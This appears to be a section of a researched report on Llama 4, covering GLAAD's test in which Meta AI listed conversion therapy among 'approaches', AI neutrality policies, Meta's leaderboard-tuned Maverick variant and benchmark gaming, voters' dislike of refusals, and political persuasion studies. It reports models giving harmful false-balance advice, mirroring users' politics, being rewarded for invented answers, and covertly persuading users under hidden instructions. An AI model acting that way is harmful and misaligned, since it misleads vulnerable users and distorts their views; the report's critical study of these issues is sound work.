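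The second and third prompts produced worse answers. GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* (2026) quotes one of them: "If you're looking for specific therapeutic approaches, some individuals explore: Conversion therapy." The model also recommended several providers, according to GLAAD's social media post of 21 April 2025, reproduced in The Advocate's *Meta AI tilts right, recommends conversion therapy*. Gay Express' *Meta Under Fire After AI Recommends ‘Conversion Therapy’* reports that the model added the caveat that many professionals "criticise this approach due to potential harm".

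GLAAD told Axios that this kind of "both-sidesism" equates "anti-LGBTQ junk-science" with established facts and "legitimizes harmful falsehoods". Neither Axios nor The Advocate printed a reply from Meta. The company had already treated the matter as settled on its social media platforms, where its rules prohibit promoting conversion therapy.

The caveat creates false balance even though it is true. Many professionals do criticise conversion therapy, but a reader would probably conclude that many others support it, when the major professional bodies all oppose it. The context makes this worse because the user had asked for help rather than an account of a debate, so listing conversion therapy among the "approaches" works as a suggestion to try it.

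However, the test shows only that Llama 4 could give such an answer, not how often it did. GLAAD has described only a handful of prompts, and one of the answers was good. It has not reported what system prompt the model had, or how Llama 3.3 answered the same prompts. The model might have learned the suggestion from web pages during pre-training, in which case an earlier Llama could have made it too. Meta's work to make the model more balanced could plausibly have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did. Olson said in 2026 that GLAAD did not know whether the problem persisted. Asking Llama 4 the same question many times would show how often it gives such an answer.

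GLAAD argues that following medical consensus and international human rights standards is a matter of accuracy, not political bias. This is right about the medical consensus, which concerns whether the practice works and whether it hurts people. But human rights standards are moral and legal commitments, not findings, so a model that treats them as settled is taking a stance. It may be right to take that stance, but accuracy can't be the only reason.

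### The critics and the case for the ideal

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that Meta's policy was "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the favour of the Trump administration. 404 Media objected to Meta's priorities, given how much research has found that AI systems discriminate against minorities. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither shows that presenting both sides is a bad goal, because a company can adopt a good policy for a bad reason and can work on two kinds of bias at once.

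Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, criticised the drop in refusals, telling Axios that refusals are "an important part of building a model" and that he didn't know why Meta would advertise having fewer of them. His worry is reasonable for dangerous requests but less persuasive for questions like the one GLAAD asked, where a refusal would have given a distressed person no help. The model's direct, accurate first answer was better than a refusal or a list of options.

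The criticism about accuracy is the most serious one. AI Magazine (2025) used the GLAAD case to distinguish political neutrality from factual accuracy. Meta's announcement does not make that distinction, and Meta did not say what Llama should do when one side of a contentious issue is wrong.

The best case for Meta's ideal starts from respect for users. Anthropic argues that people want to feel that their views are respected, and do not want a model to patronise them or push an opinion on them. A model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to help them form their own judgement. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) gives further reasons to want neutrality: it is often hard to know which view is best, reasonable people can disagree, and institutions that serve the public, such as universities and government, have practical reasons to stay out of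 political disputes. The argument is stronger for a chatbot with many users because, while an opinionated newspaper columnist competes with other columnists, a popular chatbot may repeat the same opinion in millions of private conversations.

Lecturing also seems to make people trust a model less. In the study of perceived slant by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers trusted answers more when the researchers had told the model to be neutral. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, gives a good example of what users might dislike. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The bad answer turns to the nation's unfinished work and suggests supporting causes that promote equity. The good answer is "Absolutely!", followed by friendly remarks. The user didn't ask for moral guidance and might reasonably resent it, even though nothing in the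 bad answer is false.

These are strong reasons for a model not to preach or share its opinions on moral disputes, but they don't justify giving false claims equal coverage. A model can tell a worried parent that conversion therapy doesn't work and often does harm without commenting on the parent's character or religion. Meta's ideal is compatible with accuracy if "without passing judgment" refers to people and their values, but not if it also covers factual claims.

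### How Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits on balance in their written rules. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to be accurate and comprehensive on any topic. If asked, Claude should make the best case for "most viewpoints", which leaves room for exceptions. It should also prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones.

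Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, treats balance as a default that companies building services on Claude can turn off, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice. Anthropic compares Claude's reticence about its opinions to that of professionals who deal with the public. Customers don't expect to hear a pharmacist's firm views on abortion, but they do expect to be told if two medicines are dangerous together, even if they would prefer a different answer.

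One of the traits Anthropic has trained Claude to have is trying to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This trait fits less well with accuracy. Some readers would take any accurate answer about the cause of climate change as a sign of liberal politics, so Claude could satisfy them only by being vague. Anthropic describes this training as experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

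OpenAI sorts questions by type and gives a default for each:

| Type of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the Earth flat? | Give the answer with the strongest scientific support |
| Moral | Should euthanasia be legal? | Explain laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance |
| Violation of fundamental human rights | Should slavery be legal? | Say clearly that it is wrong |
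| No real ambiguity | Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | Answer directly, without "false neutrality" |
| Request for one side | Argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys | Write the argument |

For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each significant view and to divide its attention according to how widely accepted and how well supported each view is, rather than automatically giving them equal coverage. OpenAI doesn't specify what to do when acceptance and evidence diverge, as in the invented example above, where a view could get anywhere from 2% to 40% of the answer. It also allows a model to explain that a theory or practice has no evidence behind it, but not to condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. That would have been a good rule for the question about same-sex attraction.

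OpenAI treats a refusal to discuss a controversial topic as "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly supports the status quo. On this point it agrees with Meta. OpenAI acknowledges that its neutrality may be controversial, since the model will stay neutral on matters some people find morally wrong. It also acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the rules.

Both companies' rules leave the hardest decisions to judgement. Anthropic does not say whose consensus counts, or in which country. OpenAI's exception for human rights will not look neutral to everyone. Many opponents of abortion believe it violates the right to life, and many supporters believe a ban violates the rights of women, so each group could argue that, under OpenAI's rule, the model should take its side. OpenAI can reply that almost everyone now condemns slavery while abortion still divides people,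 but that makes moral consensus the test, which would have given the wrong result on slavery in 1800.

Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have told users roughly when their models should stop giving both sides equal weight. Meta may have similar rules for Llama 4, but it has not published any. Its suggested system prompt doesn't cover what the model should do when the evidence favours one side.

### Approximating neutrality

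Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral. Part of their argument is philosophical:

- Neutrality depends on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility, and not everybody shares them.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point. A moderate view is also a political position.
- Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully verify neutrality. The consequences of an answer are uncertain, and so are the intentions behind a decision.

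They add two technical reasons. The people who select the training data and rate the answers have biases. Models also produce their answers partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

The lack of a neutral point is probably the biggest difficulty for Meta's goal of removing bias. The claim that doing nothing favours the stronger side is weaker for chatbots. If a model declines to recommend a candidate, the effect depends on where the user looks next, which may not help the stronger side. Fisher and colleagues also accept that a limited kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already agree on values such as tolerance.

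Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, so developers can still aim for it. They propose eight ways to approximate it and judge each on whether it is useful, safe, clear, fair to all viewpoints and respectful of users' control over what they see.

| Technique | What it involves | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
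| Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | It takes a side but labels the answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
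| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Safety, clarity |

No technique does well on all five criteria, and some of them conflict. A model can't give every user the same answer and also mirror each user's politics. Reflective neutrality is an especially doubtful form of neutrality. It closely resembles the mimicry that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found in Llama 4 Scout, and OpenAI tells its models not to change their stance just to agree with the user.

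Meta's ideal is closest to reasonable pluralism, which differs in covering all reasonable viewpoints, however many there are, and leaving out unreasonable ones. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, so a developer still has to decide what qualifies. Fisher and colleagues warn that the technique can produce false balance if the model presents weak positions as equally credible, and that covering many views makes answers long and tiring to read.

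They tested which of these techniques GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3 already use. On 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time. Llama 3.3 took a side without labelling its answer as biased in 8.1% of cases, compared with 20.8% for R1. This is a rough estimate for Llama 3.3 from outside Meta, but Meta counted only answers with a strong lean, so its own rate could have been quite different.

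The researchers also asked 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that they thought a model should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was trained to be careful, instead presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%.

These results depend on what the researchers considered the right kind of answer, which they acknowledge is subjective. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. When two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, agreement was only 75%. Small differences between the models therefore mean little, but the gap between Claude and GPT-4o on human rights is probably too large to be an artefact.

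The study came out in March 2025, just before Llama 4. Repeating it on Scout and Maverick, and adding questions about settled science and medicine, would show whether Meta's efforts to make its models more balanced have made them more likely to present false claims as one side of a debate.

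## The version of Llama 4 tuned for a public leaderboard

Claims about how Llama 4 handles political questions need to specify the version. Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta tuned for conversation and did not release, earned the leaderboard score of 1417 that Meta advertised. The leaderboard's voters liked it much more than the Maverick that people could download, but voters can like an answer that is neither balanced nor harmless. Meta has not said which version produced the results it reported on political questions.

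### How votes become a rating

LMArena is a public website for comparing language models. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from UC Berkeley, and is now called Arena. In each comparison, called a "battle", a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Users can ask about anything and vote for any reason.

Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents, so LMArena turns the votes into a rating that takes the opponents' strength into account. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that the site first used the Elo system, best known from chess, and later switched to the Bradley-Terry model. Elo updates the ratings after each contest, while Bradley-Terry finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together. Both translate a gap in ratings into an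 expected result in the same way. If model A has rating *Ra* and model B has rating *Rb*, A's expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400))

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win about 64% of the time. So a model can be well ahead in the ratings and still lose more than a third of its battles. The expected win rate depends only on the gap between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change it.

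When the top models' scores are close, their order can depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the first and second models in one Chatbot Arena dataset.

### What happened in April 2025

Meta gave the score of 1417 in the summary at the top of its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd*. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one sentence, Meta both praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and reported the score, which it credited to "an experimental chat version". The sentence is accurate but easy to misread, because developers couldn't use the version that earned the score, only the one whose cost Meta was describing.

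Researchers soon found fine print in Meta's materials that described the LMArena version of Maverick as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Testers also noticed that Maverick seemed to perform differently on LMArena than elsewhere. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that testers saw the difference even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt, so a missing prompt probably wasn't the cause.

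By 8 April, LMArena had published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that the independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to change its policies and to add the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard.

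The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautioned that the differences between models' scores were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above some widely used Claude models. The downloadable version was therefore not necessarily a poor model, but voters clearly liked it less than the variant. In a 2026 copy of Arena's leaderboard, the downloadable version ranks 260th. Newer models account for much of that fall, though Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is eight places higher.

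Meta may not have broken any rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta had not warned readers that the result did not apply to the model they could download. Willison, who had been impressed by the model's second place, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him: "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

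### Meta's replies and LeCun's account

Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that the leaderboard version was a chat-optimised one that "also performs well on LMArena". A few weeks later, in a podcast interview that Willison quoted on 1 May, Mark Zuckerberg said the released version had "no tuning for that at all, so it's further down", and that Meta would judge its models mainly by its products.

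Meta also faced the more serious accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets, which would have exposed the models to the answers in advance. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to services that had not finished setting up the models.

His denial is irrelevant to the leaderboard. LMArena has no fixed test set to leak, because its users keep writing new prompts. A developer can tune a model to the voters' tastes without seeing any of their prompts in advance.

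In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This is consistent with Al-Dahle's denial of training on the test, since the team could have chosen a different model for each benchmark without doing so. LeCun was well placed to hear what had happened, but by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

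### How the variant's answers differed

The published battles show that the variant wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users quickly noticed the released Maverick lacked this expressive, emoji-filled style. If asked for a dinner recipe, a model tuned this way might begin with an enthusiastic greeting and put the steps under headings with an emoji beside each, while the released model would just give the recipe.

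LMArena's "style control" setting adjusts ratings for features such as the length and formatting of answers. With style control on, the variant dropped from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. The 110-point difference from its unadjusted score of 1417 doesn't measure the effect of style, because the adjustment changes other models' scores too. Presentation therefore helped the variant, but it still ranked highly without that advantage. Voters may have preferred its content, or they may have liked qualities the setting doesn't fully capture, such as a warm tone.

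Users don't seem to have been rewarding accuracy. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*, whose reviewer read the battles, calls it baffling that users consistently preferred answers that were "often incorrect and overly verbose". This is one reviewer's impression rather than a count. LMArena published the battles, so other researchers could check the answers for errors and count how often the less accurate one won.

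### Private variants and the best of many scores

Meta had tested many other versions on LMArena without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, all in March, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had the next most on the main leaderboard, with 10. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard.

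If a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score, that score will probably be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it depends partly on luck, and the highest of many scores was probably raised by luck. If *N* equally good versions have scores with independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *σ*, the best score will on average exceed the versions' true score by *σ* times a number that grows slowly with *N*. For 27 versions, that number is about 2.

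To see how large the errors are, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% margins, *σ* is about 11, and the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high. They also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

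Arena replied that the identical copies' scores are consistent with each other because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but it doesn't address the criticism, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores is exploiting this noise. Arena's better argument is that the advantage fades as new users vote. It estimated that about 11 points would remain after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said further votes would shrink the advantage to zero.

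The two sides also disagreed about a simulation of the advantage. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which cannot both be right for the same simulation. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in quality, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The expected win shares below, calculated with the formula above, show what is at stake:

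| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected win share of the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's estimate of the advantage from 50 private tests | 11 | 52% |
| Two copies of the same model | 17 | 52% |
| Two versions of a larger Cohere model | 38 | 55% |
| Simulation, lower figure | 50 | 57% |
| Simulation, higher figure | 100 | 64% |

Even a small advantage can change a model's rank. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, and nine ranked between the two versions of the larger model. But luck of this kind does not explain why the released Maverick ranked so much lower than the variant, because they were different models and, by Zuckerberg's account, only the variant had been tuned for the leaderboard.

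In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count of 27 but rejected the claim that it favours large companies. It said that any provider can test as many variants as its capacity allows, that it had published this policy in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. It is unclear how Meta used its 27 variants. The arena-tuned variant may well have been the best of them, and the "03-26" in its name is presumably a date in the same month as the tests, but Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores.

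Private testing also gives developers data that can help their models score better. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts that users submitted rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different amounts of arena data. With none, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of test questions that resembles the arena's. With 70% arena data, it won 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, the model improved little on other tasks, so its gain on arena-style questions did not reflect a similar gain in general quality.

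Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard includes only models that the public can use or soon will. A provider that wants a listing before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules would have kept the arena-tuned variant off the leaderboard unless Meta had released it. Providers may still test several variants privately, but Arena marks the scores of models it tested before release as preliminary until it collects enough new votes.

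### How voters treat refusals

Arena voters seem to dislike refusals strongly. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, in which models won 36% of their battles normally but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. The study did not adjust for differences between the prompts, and people who submit prompts that models tend to refuse may vote differently from other users. But these differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

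A developer that wants a high rating therefore has a reason to reduce refusals, whatever its political views. But the incentive is modest for a model that already refuses rarely. Suppose one model refuses 7% of all prompts and another 2%, the two figures from Meta's claim. If each refusal lowers the chance of winning by 28 percentage points, as in Pasch's data, the second model's win rate is 1.4 percentage points higher (0.05 × 28). Between closely matched models, that adds about 10 rating points. Meta's figures cover only debated political and social topics, which are presumably a small share of what arena users ask about, so the real gain from refusing fewer political questions would be much smaller and can't have been what put the arena-tuned variant in second place.

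Kireyev measured how people react to refusals in ordinary use. The same model will sometimes answer a prompt and refuse a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so he could compare what users did next in each case. Using logs from 15 models, he looked at prompts that a moderation tool had rated at least slightly risky and checked whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. He had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. He found no clear effect in the other six.

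These results suggest that people's dislike of refusals varies a good deal with the model and its users. The method also can't distinguish users who leave in annoyance from those who accept the refusal and have nothing more to ask. Kireyev attributes his one clearly positive estimate, for GPT-3.5, to persistent users who responded to a refusal by staying to retry the request, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

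How a model refuses also affects how users react. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people react most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Participants were still more satisfied with made-up answers (hallucinations) than with refusals. A developer that trained a model on ratings like these would teach it to invent an answer when it doesn't have one.

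### Approval as a training target

When a developer trains a model on people's choices between answers, the model learns to write what people prefer. Those answers are often good ones, since most people prefer clear and correct answers to muddled and wrong ones. The Decoder quotes LMArena's defence of private testing, that if it "helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a fair argument when it comes to a chat assistant's tone, since there is no obvious reason to deny people emoji if they like them.

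The argument is weaker for political balance. Suppose 60% of the voters on a question are progressive, and everybody votes for the answer they agree with. A model that always takes the progressive side would beat one that always takes the conservative side in 60% of battles, a lead of about 70 rating points. A model that guessed each user's politics from the wording of the question and took the same side would do better than either. Training for approval could therefore give a model the lean of its voters, or teach it the kind of mimicry that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found in Llama 4 Scout.

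Approval and balance don't always conflict. Readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall trusted neutral answers more, but the researchers were asking them about political slant. An arena voter usually just wants an answer and may not notice a slant that matches their own. Pasch's result shows that voters punish a model for refusing to answer, but not whether they reward one for flattering them. Researchers could test this by showing voters pairs of answers that differ only in whether they praise the user or endorse the user's politics.

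Approval also differs from harmlessness, the goal that a model should not cause or assist harm, because only the person who asked gets to vote, not the people the response might hurt. Someone who asks for help writing threatening messages to a former partner may well prefer the model that writes them. A model could therefore rise on the leaderboard by helping with such requests, and its rating would not reflect the harm.

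Fewer refusals and less preaching, two of Meta's stated aims for Llama 4, would probably also please leaderboard voters. This makes it hard to infer a developer's motive from its model's behaviour. A developer may stop its model from lecturing users about immigration to make it fairer, or because lectures lose votes. The user gets the same answer either way, but a developer that cares only about votes has no reason to correct a slant that voters like.

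### Which Llama 4 do the political figures describe?

No source shows that Meta's political figures, which it gave for "Llama 4" without specifying a version, came from the arena-tuned variant. The announcement gives some reason to think they didn't, since Meta labelled the leaderboard score as that of an experimental version and put no such label on the political results. But if LeCun is right that the team used different models for different benchmarks, readers can't be sure that every figure describes the models they can download. His quoted remarks don't mention the political tests.

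The independent summary *The Llama 4 Herd* advises readers to check that the model on a leaderboard is exactly the one the developer released. It relies mainly on the results in Meta's model card, which describe the released models. Readers can't use the model card for the figures on political topics, because Meta published them only in the announcement.

A variant tuned for approval might refuse less than the released Maverick, because voters dislike refusals. It might also show a stronger political slant when a user's question invites one, or it might be more even-handed. Nobody outside Meta can run the tests to find out, because the variant's weights are not public. The published battles are the only substantial public record of its answers. Researchers could pick out the political prompts and count how often it refused, though if 2% of the roughly 2,000 battles were political (an invented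 share), they would have only 40 examples.

The same weights can behave differently under different system prompts, as SpeechMap found with Grok 4 Fast. The written confirmation that Arena now requires would not remove this problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy dated 30 April 2026, allowed a provider to choose a system prompt for its public model. A deployer who downloaded the same model and wrote a different prompt might get quite different answers.

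The same applies to Meta's political results. A refusal rate below 2% for Maverick with Meta's suggested prompt would be weak evidence of how often Scout refuses with a bank's customer-service prompt. Most of the outside tests in the earlier sections used Scout or the released Maverick, so they are a better guide to what deployers will get, if the prompts are similar.

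## Whether political slant is itself a harm

Meta's work on political balance is safety work, like teaching a model not to explain how to build a bomb, if slanted answers harm the people who read them. Otherwise, balance is a separate goal that may compete with safety. Experiments show that chatbots can change people's political views, sometimes by a lot, but the effect is much smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The case for calling a mild lean a harm is therefore fairly weak. It is stronger for slant that someone deliberately introduces and hides.

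### What harmlessness means

Harmlessness is the training goal that a model should not cause or assist harm. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) list helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the three criteria for an assistant aligned with human values. They write that a harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, "either directly or through subtext or bias", politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. They also write that what counts as harm varies between people, cultures and situations, and that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for the definition.

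These criteria don't mention politics. They mention bias only as a way of being offensive or discriminatory, and an answer that leans towards one party's tax policy is normally neither. Slant arguably fits better under honesty, which for Askell and colleagues includes not causing false beliefs, because a one-sided selection of facts can cause them.

Developers may leave the definition of harm to the people who compare answers during training. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, such as toxic language or help with a bank robbery. The researchers mostly let them decide what "harmless" meant. One worker might have counted a slanted answer as harmful, while another who shared the slant might not have noticed it.

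### Three ways balance can relate to harmlessness

- Balance is part of harmlessness. A slanted model harms its users by steering their opinions, or harms public debate by steering many people in the same direction.
- Balance is a separate goal. A slanted answer is a worse answer, as a badly organised one is, but it doesn't injure anyone.
- Balance is a rival of harmlessness. Serving both sides equally well sometimes means writing something that hurts a third person.

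Suppose a model writes a forceful post in favour of opening a refugee hostel in a small town. Another user then asks for an equally forceful post against it, in a week when people have been attacking refugees there. The request is lawful, but the post could make the attacks worse.

If balance is part of harmlessness, refusing the second post is also harmful, and the developer has to weigh a distorted local debate against a risk of violence. The risk of violence would probably outweigh the distortion, but the developer needs to know how much harm political slant does.

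If balance is a separate goal, the developer needs a rule about which goal comes first. It might put harmlessness first and aim for balance only among the requests that meet that standard. The model would then refuse the second post, and the developer would admit that this treats the two users unequally.

If the two goals inherently conflict, better training cannot reconcile them. The developer must either decide how much risk to accept for equal treatment or refuse both posts, which is even-handed but unhelpful. Askell and colleagues expected conflicts of this general kind. They thought it very likely that no single AI could be fully aligned with any two people, because people's desires and values differ.

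Each of the three descriptions can be right about different requests. A pair of posts about sales tax hardly endangers anyone, so treating both sides equally there doesn't make a model less safe. Whether political slant is harmful enough to be a safety problem in itself is partly an empirical question.

### What persuasive chatbots can do

The largest experiments tested chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. Averaged across conditions, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination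 of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The models included Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, but not Llama 4. Hackenburg and colleagues gave these models their own conversational training, so the results are a poor guide to Meta's chat models, but they show what others can do with open weights. The smallest Llama 3.1 moved opinions by about 6 points. The shift rose to about 9 points when a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn, which made the small Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

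Votes for well-known candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published in Nature, also in December 2025. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

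The chatbots were better at winning over opponents than at encouraging supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Scientific American reports more striking results among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. In Massachusetts, the effect reached double digits on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so these studies did not test hidden slant.

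### From persuasion to slant

A slanted assistant usually answers questions without trying to win an argument. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this situation in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. Participants asked it about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, and consulted it while dividing a city budget among four services.

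People moved towards the model's side even when it was not their own. Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Only 54% of those who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and recognising it made no detectable difference to its influence. However, the slant came from explicit instructions on each topic, so it was probably stronger than most models' default lean. The study also measured only immediate effects.

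In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested models' default political lean by having 695 registered US voters discuss Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo or Meta's Llama 3 70B for five exchanges. Another 240 voters wrote down their thoughts without using a chatbot. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden in conversation, Llama 3 the most.

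Compared with the control group, people's leaning towards Biden rose by 1.5 points out of 100 after talking with Llama 3, 1.7 with Claude and 2.3 with GPT-4. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models by these effects. The results suggest that models, including one of Meta's, can shift voters slightly without being instructed to.

In Potter and colleagues' best-known result, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This effect sounds larger partly because they counted any leaning towards a candidate as a full vote, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 out of 100 became a Biden voter. The experiment also could not show whether people responded to the models' slant, to useful information about policies, or to something else about the conversation.

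Even a short factual summary can have some effect on readers' opinions. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's accounts of two historical events with Wikipedia's. The study had 1,912 readers, according to the press release *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026). Karell told AlphaGalileo, in *AI's hidden bias*, that the summaries could influence opinions even when they were accurate and nobody had asked for persuasion. He called the effects modest but said they could compound for frequent users.

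*AI Chatbot Biases Influence Public Political Opinions* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, classes biased chatbots' influence on political opinions as "indirect harm to communities". This reflects the view that political balance is part of harmlessness, but the entry is not an official OECD position. It also treats a change of opinion as harmful in itself, an assumption that needs to be justified.

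### What happens in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, participants had to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people choose what to talk about. They built an assistant and had 3,160 participants use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

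| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude | Change in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change in support was not distinguishable from zero. The effect was small partly because the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

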